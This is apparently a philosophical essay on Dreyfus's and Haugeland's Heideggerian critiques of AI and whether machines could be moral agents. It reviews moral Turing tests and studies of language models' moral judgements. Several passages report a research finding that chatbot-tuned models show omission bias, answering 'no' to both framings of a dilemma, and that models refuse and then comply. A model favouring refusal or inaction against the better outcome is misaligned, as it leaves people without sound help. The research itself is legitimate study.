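Dreyfus found what he was looking for in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who studied how rabbits perceive and learn smells. On Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs until it finds food. Finding food strengthens the connections between neurons that were active together in the rabbit's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. The next time the rabbit is hungry and meets a similar smell, the whole bulb becomes active and settles into a characteristic pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released. Freeman called the state the bulb settles into an "attractor".

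He found that the pattern depended on what the smell had come to mean for the rabbit, not directly on the stimulus. Learning a new smell also changed the patterns for all the old ones. The smell of carrots therefore puts the brain into a state that already reflects the rabbit's whole history with carrots, and the rabbit is ready to eat. There is no separate record about carrots that the brain must find and interpret.

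If Freeman is right, the past can bear on the present without any search for the relevant item. Freeman had programmed his model on a digital computer, and Dreyfus thought it might be a step towards a genuinely Heideggerian AI, though he added that this remained to be seen. In a note, Dreyfus suggested supplementing the model with temporal difference reinforcement learning, in which a system gradually learns what reward to expect and changes what it is doing when the expected reward drops.

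It is much less clear whether the model explains human common sense. Dreyfus had long used the example of betting on a horse. A bettor can usually rely on the jockey, the horse's age and its past performance, but a good handicapper who hears that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, will see that this could decide the race. Since anything might turn out to be relevant to anything else, Dreyfus wrote, the ability to see what matters "seems magical". By the end of the 2007 paper he no longer found it mysterious, because past learning changes how the world as a whole appears to us.

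This is optimistic, because Freeman's recordings suggest only that what a rabbit learns about one smell affects its response to others. That falls far short of explaining how a person connects goldenrod with a bet. But Dreyfus's enthusiasm for the model matters to the argument about machines, because he accepted that the regress could end in a physical process without explicit rules, and that a computer could model this process.

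### A "cannot" of principle or of practice?

Dreyfus did not think Freeman's model was enough. Things are significant to people because of their needs, their size, how they move and how they understand themselves. He concluded that to act intelligently in the human world, a machine would have to run a detailed simulation of a human body, including human wants, pleasures and pains and the effects of growing up in a particular culture. He thought supercomputers containing such detailed models of bodies and brains "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

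That is a judgement about what engineers will be able to do. Dreyfus says that the machine would need all this for things to be significant to it, but he gives no argument that things would still lack significance for a machine that had it. One could object that a simulated need is not a real need, just as a simulated storm is not wet, but Dreyfus doesn't raise this objection.

The 1972 book is more mixed. In its preface Anthony Oettinger, a computer scientist at Harvard, quotes Dreyfus as saying that there is no reason "in principle" why one could not build an artificial embodied agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. Dreyfus asked only whether one could do it with a digital computer, and he sometimes claimed that this was impossible. He argued, for example, that no set of rules could cover every way of breaking the rules of a language and still being understood,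 because a speaker could always break those rules too. He also thought it might well be impossible in principle to put human situations into a formal system. He knew the difference between what is impractical and what is theoretically impossible, since he criticised Bar-Hillel for leaving it unclear which of the two applied to fully automatic translation.

Dreyfus argued that common sense can't, in principle, be produced from explicit rules and context-free facts. He also had practical doubts about building anything that shared enough of the human body and human life. Roden-Bow needs more than this, because he calls the difficulty of replicating everyday existence "insurmountable" and draws a conclusion about even a "futuristic perfected" weapon. Practical doubts have little bearing on a perfected machine, because its engineers have by hypothesis overcome the practical difficulties. Dreyfus's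 argument in principle applies to such a machine only if it works by the kind of rules he was attacking.

### Machines that learn

Many systems don't work that way. According to Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, computer pioneers were already divided in the early 1950s between those who wanted to use the machines to manipulate symbols and those who wanted to model the brain. The second group's successors build neural networks, in which many simple units pass signals to each other. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network gives good answers. Nobody has to write a rule saying that toy boxes go in playpens, and the network need not contain one.

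A network still runs on a digital computer, which follows rules for arithmetic, but this does not bring the regress back. Dreyfus objected that the programmers of symbolic programs had to make the rules explicit at the level where the program dealt with meanings and situations. He explicitly said that the trouble was not that these programs ultimately came down to operations on binary numbers. A network's rules for adding and multiplying apply in the same way whether the sentence is about a playpen or a spy, and the context has its effect through the numbers being added and multiplied.

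Dreyfus accepted that neural networks fitted his own view of intelligence much better than symbolic programs did. But Brey reports that he objected that they would fail to generalise as people do. Someone who has only ever eaten apples indoors doesn't wonder whether apples are edible outdoors. A network would also need a way to determine which differences to ignore, and potentially everything a person knows is relevant to that. Dreyfus therefore expected that a network would need something like the complexity of a human brain, a body similar to ours and a similar upbringing. Brey added in 2001 that a network with millions of processors was impractical.

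Language models are now far larger than the networks Brey described, but they still have no body or childhood. They routinely handle sentences about boxes in pens and unwanted kites. These famous examples may well appear in their training text, but the models also handle new ones that users make up. Brey's discussion of embodiment helps explain how this could be. He distinguished the claim that intelligence needs a body from the claim that it needs one in order to develop, and found both less convincing for abstract thought than for perceiving and manipulating objects.

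### The alternative that Dreyfus missed

In *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, Martin and Williams (2025) suggest what went wrong. They think Dreyfus argued by elimination, and they reconstruct the argument from what he wrote about chess.

Dennett and others accused Dreyfus of having claimed that computers would never play good chess, and a computer beat him at MIT in 1967. Martin and Williams checked his original report and found only the remark that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one particular program in 1960. Dreyfus accepted that computers could play chess in principle, but he also classed it as an "uncomputable" game, meaning that no computer could deal with it in practice by listing all the possibilities. Martin and Williams ask what justified his calling chess uncomputable.

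A computer can master some games by tracing every possible sequence of moves. This works for noughts and crosses but is hopeless for chess, which Claude Shannon estimated has at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. Other games have a mathematical shortcut. In nim, two players take turns to remove any number of matches from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can win by leaving an even number of ones in every column when the number of matches in each row is written in binary. From rows of three, four and five, you take two matches from the row of three. This leaves one, four and five, or 001, 100 and 101 in binary, and you can win from there without looking ahead. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for chess.

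The last option Dreyfus considered was to search only the promising moves, using rules of thumb to find them. He argued that good players know when to break such rules, and that they spot promising moves through a trained perception they can't put into rules. With all three options ruled out, a computer seemed to have no practical way to play chess like an expert.

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It calculated on a vast scale, but it also stored 700,000 games by grandmasters. (Brey describes them as Kasparov's own games, but Martin and Williams rely on accounts by members of the Deep Blue team.) When a position matched one in the store, Deep Blue checked what the earlier players had done, how strong they were and how their games had ended, and gave a bonus to moves with a good record. Sometimes it played such a move without calculating. Martin and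 Williams call this a "neglected alternative". The grandmasters could not have stated their know-how as rules, but they didn't need to, because Deep Blue could use their moves.

Martin and Williams think language models do something similar with text. People who write about birthday parties rarely explain what a present is, but what they write depends on their knowing, and a model can learn the resulting patterns without anyone stating that knowledge. Dreyfus was right that experts couldn't write down their common sense as a list of rules, but if he thought a machine couldn't benefit from it in any other way, he was wrong.

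They stretch the comparison, though, when they call Deep Blue's store an early example of a large language model. The store was no help in a position that none of the grandmasters had reached, whereas a language model responds to sentences that nobody has written before. The relevance problem concerns such new cases.

A Heideggerian could also welcome their account. If the common sense in a model's answers comes from the people who wrote the text, the model may be no more present at the party than a photograph album is. But a Heideggerian who replies this way is making a point about how the machine exists, and is giving up the claim that machines can't do what people do.

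### Unfamiliar situations

If stored human performance were the whole explanation, machines should do badly where they have little of it to draw on. Researchers could test this by giving a machine a newly invented computer game without instructions, so that it had to find out what the available actions do and what counts as winning.

Pengi would not help here, because its programmers built in the significance of ice blocks. A machine that learned to play well would have discovered for itself what mattered, so nobody could object that it handled only what its programmers had marked as relevant.

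It would still be a game, though. Dreyfus complained that early AI researchers avoided the relevance problem by working in "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which only a few features could matter. A player without instructions doesn't know at first which features matter, but they are all on the screen, unlike in a real horse race, where a jockey's quarrel with an owner might matter. The game also wouldn't test the bodily skill that Dreyfus thought was basic. A far better test would be whether a robot could look after a stranger's house for a month, coping with a burst pipe and a neighbour's lost cat. A high score in the game would be little evidence that any robot could do this.

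The second step of Roden-Bow's argument is doubtful even without such tests. The builders of a language model choose its training data and what to reward, but they don't select in advance the features it uses to tell a playpen from a fountain pen, although according to that step they must. One can still hold that nothing *matters* to the model, as Haugeland did about computers, but the failures of symbolic AI are not evidence for this.

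### From background to self-awareness

Even if machines lack the background, Roden-Bow's inference that they will also lack self-awareness holds only if nothing could be self-aware without that background.

The background consists of know-how. *Dreyfus Searle Debate* (2019) compares Dreyfus's views with those of the philosopher John Searle, who described the background as a set of mental capacities that make all representing possible but are not themselves representations. Knowing how to get through a door would be an example, and people can do it without thinking about themselves. Dreyfus goes further, saying that when people are coping at their best, the distinction between them and their equipment vanishes. A skilled driver in traffic relies heavily on the background and may hardly be aware of herself.

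Animals raise a further difficulty. In a note to the 2007 paper, Dreyfus says he is setting aside uniquely human meaning to concentrate on the kind of significance that people share with animals. Freeman's rabbits respond to what matters in their surroundings, but people don't blame rabbits for what they do. So even a machine with everything Dreyfus admired in Freeman's model might lack the self-awareness that moral agency is supposed to require.

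None of this shows that something *without* a background could be self-aware, and Heidegger offers a reason to think it couldn't. If understanding oneself means knowing how to be a nurse or a farmer, then self-understanding depends on a world in which there are nurses and farmers. Something with no world would have no self of this kind to understand. This is probably the best argument available to Roden-Bow, though he doesn't give it.

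Dreyfus's argument would support a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. A machine might keep track of its own actions, foresee their consequences and recognise that it, not another aircraft, had bombed the column, all without understanding itself as Heidegger's nurse does. One would still have to show that this thinner self-awareness is not enough for responsibility. The argument also requires only that a self-aware being has some world, not necessarily a human one. Intelligent aliens who had never heard of birthdays, chairs or surrender would lack most of the human background, but we could not safely conclude that they lacked self-awareness.

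Sparrow's aircraft makes the gap in the inference easier to see. Recognising a surrender takes the sort of understanding Dreyfus had in mind, because a white cloth may be a flag or somebody's washing, and raised hands may be a trick. If no machine could tell the difference, the aircraft in the story could not exist, and there would be nothing to blame. If a machine could tell the difference as well as a pilot can, its performance would give us no reason to think it lacked the background, let alone self-awareness. Roden-Bow would need a separate argument that such an aircraft wasn't aware of itself, and Dreyfus's work on the relevance problem doesn't supply one.

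## Whether human-like performance closes the gap

Roden-Bow answered the objection that AI is coming closer to human intelligence by citing Dreyfus. The objection deserves a fuller statement than he gave it:

1. Being a moral agent consists in having certain capacities, such as recognising moral reasons, foreseeing consequences and controlling what one does in the light of both.
2. Machines have been acquiring capacities like these one after another.
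3. There is no capacity on the list that a machine could never acquire, and none that would prevent it from having the rest.
4. So a machine could have all of them, and it would then be a moral agent.

People who find this convincing usually point to the second step. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* lists the familiar milestones: Deep Blue at chess, Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, AlphaGo at Go in 2016 and ChatGPT in academic exams by 2022. It adds that the frontier between human and machine tasks seems to be "constantly shifting in favor of AI".

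But the conclusion follows from the first and third steps alone, and if they are true now, they were also true in 1950. Past progress matters only as evidence for the third step, because each capacity a machine acquires leaves fewer that might be out of reach. A Heideggerian will usually reject the first step and argue that existing as a person is not a matter of having capacities.

*Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that Moor considered it an "open and empirical question" how much knowledge of ethics robots could acquire. Researchers have since asked language models moral questions in many experiments.

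### Moral Turing tests

A computer passes the Turing test if human judges can't tell its answers from a person's. The philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed a version with questions about morality. They noticed that a machine could fail it by giving better answers than people do, so they also proposed a comparative version, which a machine passes if judges consider its answers at least as moral as a human's.

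Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried modified versions of both on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. They first asked 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Some were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the best student answer for each act with the first answer GPT-4 gave. A final sample of 286 US adults then compared the pairs without being told that a computer had written any of the answers, and only seven guessed that one had.

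The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational, and agreed with them more. Their ratings for compassion, emotion and bias did not differ reliably. The preference for GPT-4 was widespread but mild. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 10 (choosing GPT-4 every time), the median for overall quality was 1.4. The participants were then told that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and 80 per cent of them picked it out more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Its answers were somewhat longer than the students', which may have helped the participants identify them.

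Explaining what is wrong with armed robbery is fairly easy, and first-year students are not moral experts. Danica Dillion and colleagues used a much stronger human comparison, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In their first study, 501 US adults rated moral explanations from the older GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice that GPT-4o and Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist", gave on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and about equally nuanced.

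Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* describes a separate study in which students, ethics experts and 100 online evaluators saw no significant difference in value between GPT-4's advice and that of the columnist, Appiah. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in the article that a rater who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah thought about long and earnestly.

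Raters also respond to things other than moral quality. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to style. Dillion's team found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them.

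Even if the raters were right, they were judging advice, and giving good moral advice doesn't guarantee acting on it. A columnist may write wisely about honesty and still cheat on his taxes. Sparrow's aircraft could write an excellent essay on the duty to accept a surrender and then bomb the surrendering soldiers.

### Saying no twice

Other experiments test the models' consistency rather than people's opinions of their answers. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to four language models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. The models answered the cooperation problems more altruistically than the people did. In the dilemmas, they showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would do more good.

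A second study, with 474 participants, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Most of the models, unlike the people, leaned towards "no" with either wording, so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. A third study, with 491 participants, found the same biases in everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) explains that the last study looked for the source of the two biases by comparing versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version its developers had tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the version without that tuning showed neither. A bias that looks like a failure to grasp morality may therefore come from training meant to make the model behave well. If so, it is a poor example of a limit that machines can never overcome.

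In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a deer is badly injured. In the first version, a friend will kill it only if told to, and the model must say whether to tell him to. In the second, the friend will kill the deer unless stopped, and the model must say whether to stop him. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias because the model has favoured inaction rather than a particular outcome.

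The rate varied widely among the eight models Lee and colleagues tested. The smaller Llama model answered no to both questions in 49 per cent of pairs, and the larger one in 11 per cent. The larger model also had a lower rate in the Gemma family (30 per cent, against 55 for the smaller) and the Qwen family (17 against 27). Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, 6 per cent, but it answered *yes* to both questions in another 23 per cent of pairs, which is just as inconsistent. The researchers had selected scenarios on which moral theories disagree. In a random sample of the scenarios they started with, the average rate was 17 per cent instead of 30.

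Saying no twice isn't always a mistake. A person might think that the deer is the friend's business, or that killing is morally different from letting die. An answer that depends on how the options are labelled is harder to defend. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgements, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgements did not hold up.

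Newer models' moral preferences aren't always closer to people's, either. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit somebody. In several respects, most models in the GPT-4o family had stronger preferences than both people and the earlier GPT-4 family. For example, their preference for sparing the law-abiding scored 0.8 on a scale of how much a feature affects the choice, compared with 0.4 for people. Because the human average is not a moral standard, this difference might be a fault or an improvement.

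The results support a modest version of the second step. Some models give advice that many people find at least as good as an expert's, and in each model family that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model was more consistent. Many of the failures come from small or now old models, so they are weak evidence of what the best current systems can do.

### Performance and competence

Much of the work published in 2026 concerns whether a good answer comes from the right kind of source. *Moral performance* is producing acceptable answers, and *moral competence* is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) credits the distinction to Haas and colleagues, who warn that a model may reproduce the outward form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments, which they call the "facsimile problem".

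*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further difficulties that Haas and colleagues identified: moral questions involve many considerations, some of them irrelevant, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks instead of having one of its own. A model's answers are also hard to interpret. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Sonnet sometimes declined to answer dilemmas on the ground that an AI has no moral preferences, then made a choice after a standard follow-up request. Both the disclaimer and the choice are outputs of the same training, so neither settles whether the model has moral preferences.

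Researchers have tried to get closer to measuring competence by examining models' reasoning. Kilov and colleagues scored how well models identify, weigh and combine the morally relevant features of a case, using an ethicist's work as the baseline. Evaluations like this are unusual. Snoswell and colleagues found in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) that even evaluations that look at a model's justifications tend not to test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

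Using one model to grade another doesn't help much, because someone would first have to establish that the grader is competent. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares this to "having the students mark each other's homework". It proposes checking whether a model picks out the same moral features when a case is changed in ways that shouldn't matter morally. A model that fails this test has probably not understood the case, but passing shows only that its performance is stable, as a very good imitation of understanding would also be.

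These measurements concern competence in a fairly thin sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* says that if "competence" is reserved for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models don't have it. A Heideggerian would agree and add that no refinement of the tests could detect it.

### Graff on moral sensitivity

Joris Graff thinks machines will have trouble much earlier, with functional moral agency. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024), he sets full agency aside and asks whether a machine could reliably do the right thing across a wide range of situations. He argues that this takes *moral sensitivity*, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how. Following philosophers influenced by Aristotle, such as John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum, he holds that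 no set of rules can capture this skill.

Suppose a care robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine and he refuses. Whether it should alert his family depends on whether he is thinking clearly and whether his family is overbearing or has good reason to worry. A rule to alert only families who are "appropriately concerned" leads to a moral version of Dreyfus's regress, because the robot then needs more rules for recognizing appropriate concern, which people can show by their tone of voice or by how often they visit.

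Systems that learn from examples don't need such rules, but Graff, like Dreyfus, doubts that they will generalise as people do. Any finite set of examples can be continued in indefinitely many ways. People mostly continue in the same way because they share what Wittgenstein called a "form of life", which includes similar bodies, reactions and upbringing. Neural networks don't share it, and they sometimes generalise in ways that strike people as absurd. A network that correctly labels a picture as a panda may label it as a gibbon after a change that no human would notice.

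Against the objection that more training will make such errors rare, Graff argues that moral situations are much harder to turn into training examples than pictures or text, because what matters may include memories that two people share. He also points out that people can correct each other and see whether the correction was understood, but he says nobody can ask a neural network to imagine another person's point of view.

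The bias towards "no" is a good example of the odd generalisation that Graff predicted. His point about correction is less convincing now, because anyone can ask a language model to consider the patient's point of view, and it will often revise its advice sensibly. Graff can't object that this isn't real understanding, because he explicitly allows that functional competence might consist of information processing without moral understanding.

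He also concedes that a learning system could in principle do the right thing often enough, but he objects that people would lack good grounds for confidence that it would keep doing so. This objection is a strong reason not to leave the care robot unsupervised, so Graff recommends limiting such machines to narrow areas of public morality. But it does not show that the robot could never be a functional moral agent.

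### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus's general objection to arguments from progress was that they commit what Bar-Hillel called the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that an early success is the first step on a path that leads to the goal. Someone climbing a hill gets steadily higher but will not reach the sky that way. In early AI, for example, researchers built many programs that did well on small tasks but failed outside test conditions. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* compares this to building a concept car that nobody can drive off the lot.

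Dreyfus is right that past progress doesn't guarantee further progress unless the remaining steps resemble the ones already taken. GPT-4o's success against Appiah was some reason to expect better advice from later models, but hardly any reason to expect that people would one day be justified in resenting a model.

The objection doesn't show that the goal is out of reach, though. To know that more progress of the same kind is useless, one has to know that it can't lead to the goal. Dreyfus's record shows how hard that is to judge. He was right that symbolic AI was a poor first step towards ordinary conversation, but machines got there by another route. Anyone who wants to use the first-step fallacy against a *moral* machine has to say what the remaining steps are and why no approach could achieve them.

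### A gap that capability cannot close

In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Heman Shakeri (2026) of the University of Virginia's School of Data Science accepts that modern AI has escaped the limits of explicit rules and that the engineering works. But he thinks it lacks the existential structure Heidegger calls care, and he describes this lack as "not a capability gap to be closed with better algorithms". He calls the pursuit of human-like general intelligence a category error.

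Shakeri also claims that the difference explains why machines go wrong. He describes a medical triage system that cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients, a policing system that maximises arrests by sending officers back to neighbourhoods that are already over-policed, and a recommendation system that promotes outrage because outrage gets clicks. Each system does what its objective requires but, according to Shakeri, can't question whether it should be optimising that objective, whereas a manager who schedules her staff by algorithm may at least feel that something is deeply wrong.

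If this is a claim about what machines can *do*, it is easy to test. One could tell a language model to apply the triage rule and see whether it objects that the rule treats very sick people unfairly. Models often raise objections like this. The three systems in Shakeri's examples were never built to discuss their objectives, so their failure to object is weak evidence of what machines can do.

Shakeri could reply that the model objects only because its training rewarded that kind of answer. That would be a claim about how the machine exists, and, as with Dreyfus's argument, no performance could support or refute it.

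Shakeri treats errors in performance as evidence for his argument. Image generators sometimes draw trousers with three legs, and he calls such errors the "empirical signature" of a system that has no world in which trousers are for wearing. But if these errors are evidence that the system has no world, then consistently drawing trousers correctly should be at least some evidence that it has one.

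It can be fair to treat success and failure differently, because good moral judgement may be necessary for moral agency without being sufficient. A machine that judges badly would then fail to qualify, while one that judges well might still lack something else. On this view, a particular model's omission bias counts against that model but doesn't reveal a permanent difference between machines and people, since the next model may not have it.

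Shakeri's wording sometimes suggests a weaker conclusion. He says that people can "in principle" feel the anxiety that calls their projects into question, and that AI systems "as currently conceived" have no structure that would allow this. That compares what people could do with how engineers design machines now. A fair comparison would also include what machines could in principle become.

### Can the capacities come separately?

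In *What Artificial Intelligence will never be* (2026), Alessio Salviato argues that engineers could not assemble a moral agent from separate parts, such as judgement and empathy, because the parts depend on one another. In Salviato's view, judging well in a new situation requires imagination, which requires care for others and recognition of them as people with dignity. Care and recognition involve feelings, and feelings require *qualia*, the felt quality of experience.

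This seems to imply that a machine without feelings would judge badly in new situations. But Salviato grants, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine might respond well to cases it has never seen, and he says that AI could become better than people at producing acceptable decisions by some criteria. So by "judging well" he must mean seeing reasons *as* reasons, from the inside, and not just reliably reaching good decisions. An unfeeling machine may well be unable to judge in that sense, but the chain no longer rules out anything an observer could see the machine do.

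The claim that the capacities depend on one another is plausible about people. Children develop moral judgement and concern for others together, and each improves the other. But this also shows that interdependent capacities can develop gradually. The argument from progress is that a machine could have all the capacities, which doesn't require engineers to install them one at a time. If the capacities do depend on one another, they might have to develop together in a machine as well.

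Salviato also asks how a machine could learn morality by reward when nobody has the correct answers in advance. Training often uses a known target, which morality often doesn't provide. But some parents raise decent children without having the correct answers in advance either.

### Whether the doubt extends to people

Anyone who holds that behaviour can't show moral understanding in a machine needs to explain why it can show it in a person. We can't directly observe whether another person sees reasons as reasons. People also learn to talk about morality from others, and the students in the study by Aharoni and colleagues had probably heard most of their reasons before.

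Graff's answer draws on the philosopher Stanley Cavell. When somebody breaks a promise and offers an excuse, people attend to her tone of voice and to whether she tried to call the promise off first. These signs mean what they do only among those who share a form of life. Graff cites Wittgenstein's remark that we can say that something sees or is conscious only if it is a living human being or resembles or behaves like one, and he extends this to moral competence. But a machine might come to behave like a human being, and it could then count as morally competent by this criterion, which Graff does not want.

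A better answer looks at what causes the behaviour. If the neighbour apologises with tears in her eyes, the likeliest explanation is remorse much like anyone else's, because she has the same sort of brain and a similar upbringing. An apology from a language model has another good explanation, which is that developers trained it on an enormous number of apologies by people who were sorry. One can therefore doubt the model without doubting the neighbour. (Heidegger would deny that people ordinarily infer anything of the kind about each other, but the explanation is there for anyone who starts to wonder.)

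This makes the model's words weak evidence of moral understanding, but it isn't evidence that the model has none. If a student has seen the answers before an exam, a perfect score doesn't show whether she knows the subject.

Evidence against a difference in kind could come from a machine that had never encountered human talk about right and wrong. Suppose it operated among other machines, protested when one of them cheated it, and made amends without prompting after cheating another. Copying people could not explain this behaviour. A sceptic might still look for a simpler explanation, such as a strategy for keeping partners, but biologists face the same difficulty when they study cooperation among animals.

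### Did evolution produce Dasein by degrees?

Two things can be clearly different even if there is no sharp line between them. People descend from animals, which on Heidegger's view are not Dasein. The change took a great many generations, and there was presumably no first person raised by parents who weren't people. French developed from Latin in a similar way, and no generation of Latin speakers had children who spoke French.

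A Heideggerian may reply that evolution explains how bodies changed, not how anyone came to have a world. But unless there have always been people, beings that exist as Dasein came after beings that did not. So improving by small steps can't in itself prevent machines from becoming Dasein.

Shakeri considers a related objection, that optimisation can't be what separates machines from living things because animals do it too. According to a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an animal's brain works by minimising its prediction errors. Shakeri replies that a zebra does this as part of a life it can lose, while an AI system only minimises error. He says a zebra can run minutes after birth because its nervous system encodes the stakes of survival, and he identifies those stakes with being-toward-death.

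Heidegger reserved being-toward-death for Dasein. If zebras also have it, Shakeri's requirement seems to be a vulnerable living body, and he has to explain why zebras are not moral agents. If they lack it, evolution produced creatures with that structure from creatures without it, and he has to explain why engineers could never do the same.

He could reply that evolution began with living things, which already had something to lose, and that training on text does not. This is reasonable, and the first-step fallacy is most useful here. Evolution gradually led to Dasein, but it doesn't follow that every gradual process will, including training a model to write better advice.

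Haugeland's conformists move towards Dasein by correcting one another until they have norms to uphold. If that is the right path, a more relevant sign of progress might be machines that hold themselves and others to norms, and keep doing so when nobody rewards them for it. An experiment that asks people to rate a paragraph about armed robbery doesn't measure this.

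## Caring, death and having something at stake

A machine might give excellent moral advice without caring what people do with it. Some Heideggerians think this lack of care is what really keeps machines from being moral agents. A driver who carelessly hits a cyclist didn't care enough about cyclists, but he does care about other things, such as getting home on time. People can therefore reasonably demand that he care about cyclists too. If nothing matters to a machine, people have nothing to appeal to in demanding that it care. Sparrow's aircraft could list every reason against bombing the surrendering soldiers and still not care whether they died.

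Better performance by machines doesn't refute this version of the argument. But the argument does need a reason to think that nothing *could* matter to a machine, and even the philosophers who developed it disagree about whether anything could.

### What it takes to read a story

Haugeland gave the argument its slogan in a 1979 paper, "Understanding Natural Language", where he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". The paper is about understanding texts, not ethics. Lemelin (2025) explains in *Haugeland’s understanding* that Haugeland described four ways in which making sense of one thing depends on a larger whole.

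A chess move makes sense only given the rules and the moves before it. An ordinary sentence depends on common sense. If somebody left a raincoat in the bathtub "because it was still wet", readers know that "it" means the raincoat, since people hang up wet raincoats. A detective story also depends on where the plot might go, because a remark about a locked window may turn out to be a clue. Haugeland's last kind of dependence, "existential holism", concerns the reader's own life.

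Suppose a man in a story leaves a letter from his brother unopened for three weeks. The narrator never mentions shame, but a reader recognises it because she also has people she could disappoint and a self-image that a letter could damage. Haugeland thought that to care about guilt, folly or self-respect, a being must care about who it is over its whole life. He concluded that "only such a being can read", and thought this applied to everyday conversation as much as to literature.

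When Haugeland wrote, programs were bad at stories, and this seemed to be partly because nothing mattered to them. Lemelin accepts that language models now pass the tests of rules, common sense and plot. ChatGPT correctly says that the raincoat was wet, and researchers who ran the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of ambiguous sentences, concede that models have beaten it. Models can usually explain the unopened letter too. If Haugeland meant that a machine with nothing at stake would misread stories, he seems to have been wrong.

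Lemelin interprets him differently, as meaning that caring changes what all the other abilities are. Engineers therefore couldn't add it as a component to a system that already understands rules and plots. People say that birds and aeroplanes both fly, although they do it differently, but Lemelin denies that people and language models both read. In his view, the model's answers about the letter, however good, come from some other activity.

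This saves the claim but makes it less useful. If "understanding" includes caring by definition, then a machine that doesn't care doesn't understand, but a Heideggerian still has to show that moral agency requires this kind of understanding.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) replied to a later book in which Haugeland called the reader's personal stake "ego involvement". It argued that a system might understand ego involvement without simulating the processes behind it, and could simulate ego involvement without having it. Both points count against Haugeland's claim about understanding, but the second supports the Heideggerian argument about moral agency, because a machine that perfectly simulated a personal stake might still have nothing at stake.

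In 1979 Haugeland wrote that machines "(at present)" lack personality and that nothing can therefore really matter to them, but he didn't say that this would always be true.

### Commitment to getting things right

Haugeland later became much less open to the possibility. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview by Costas Pagondiotis for a Greek journal, he said he was "quite confident" that computational machines cannot take responsibility for what they value and do.

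Haugeland starts with what makes a thought be about something. The marks on a map are about a town only because people use them that way. People's thoughts can't all get their meaning from someone else's, or nothing would have meaning in the first place. Some meaning must therefore be what Haugeland called "original". He argued in *Authentic intentionality* (2002) that original meaning requires an ability to accept responsibility. A thought is about something only if it can be wrong about that thing, and Haugeland held that being wrong has to matter to somebody.

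Haugeland's main example was science. Scientists stake their theories on how experiments turn out, and someone who didn't mind a conflict between theory and observation couldn't be a scientist. Usually a scientist works on the conflict until it is resolved. But sometimes years of effort fail, and she has to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory, along with much of what she took herself to be. Haugeland identified the willingness to face this possibility with Heidegger's authenticity, and he thought that at least some people must sometimes have it for there to be any original meaning.

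None of this shows that a machine couldn't have such commitments. To argue that it couldn't, Haugeland claimed that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, whereas a computer can't refuse to execute its highest-priority program. He considered the reply that a person who refuses an order for reasons of conscience is also just obeying a higher-priority rule, and called it "absurd, and even vile".

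Another of Haugeland's answers in the same interview undermines his argument. Searle had pointed out that he could follow English instructions for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Haugeland replied that this was beside the point, because Searle was only playing the processor, and researchers had hoped that the *whole system* would understand. But the processor is also the part that can't refuse an instruction. Neurons can't refuse to fire either, yet people disobey orders. Language models often decline to do what a user asks. This may have nothing to do with conscience, but the fact that their chips execute every instruction doesn't settle whether it does.

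### Reckoning and judgement

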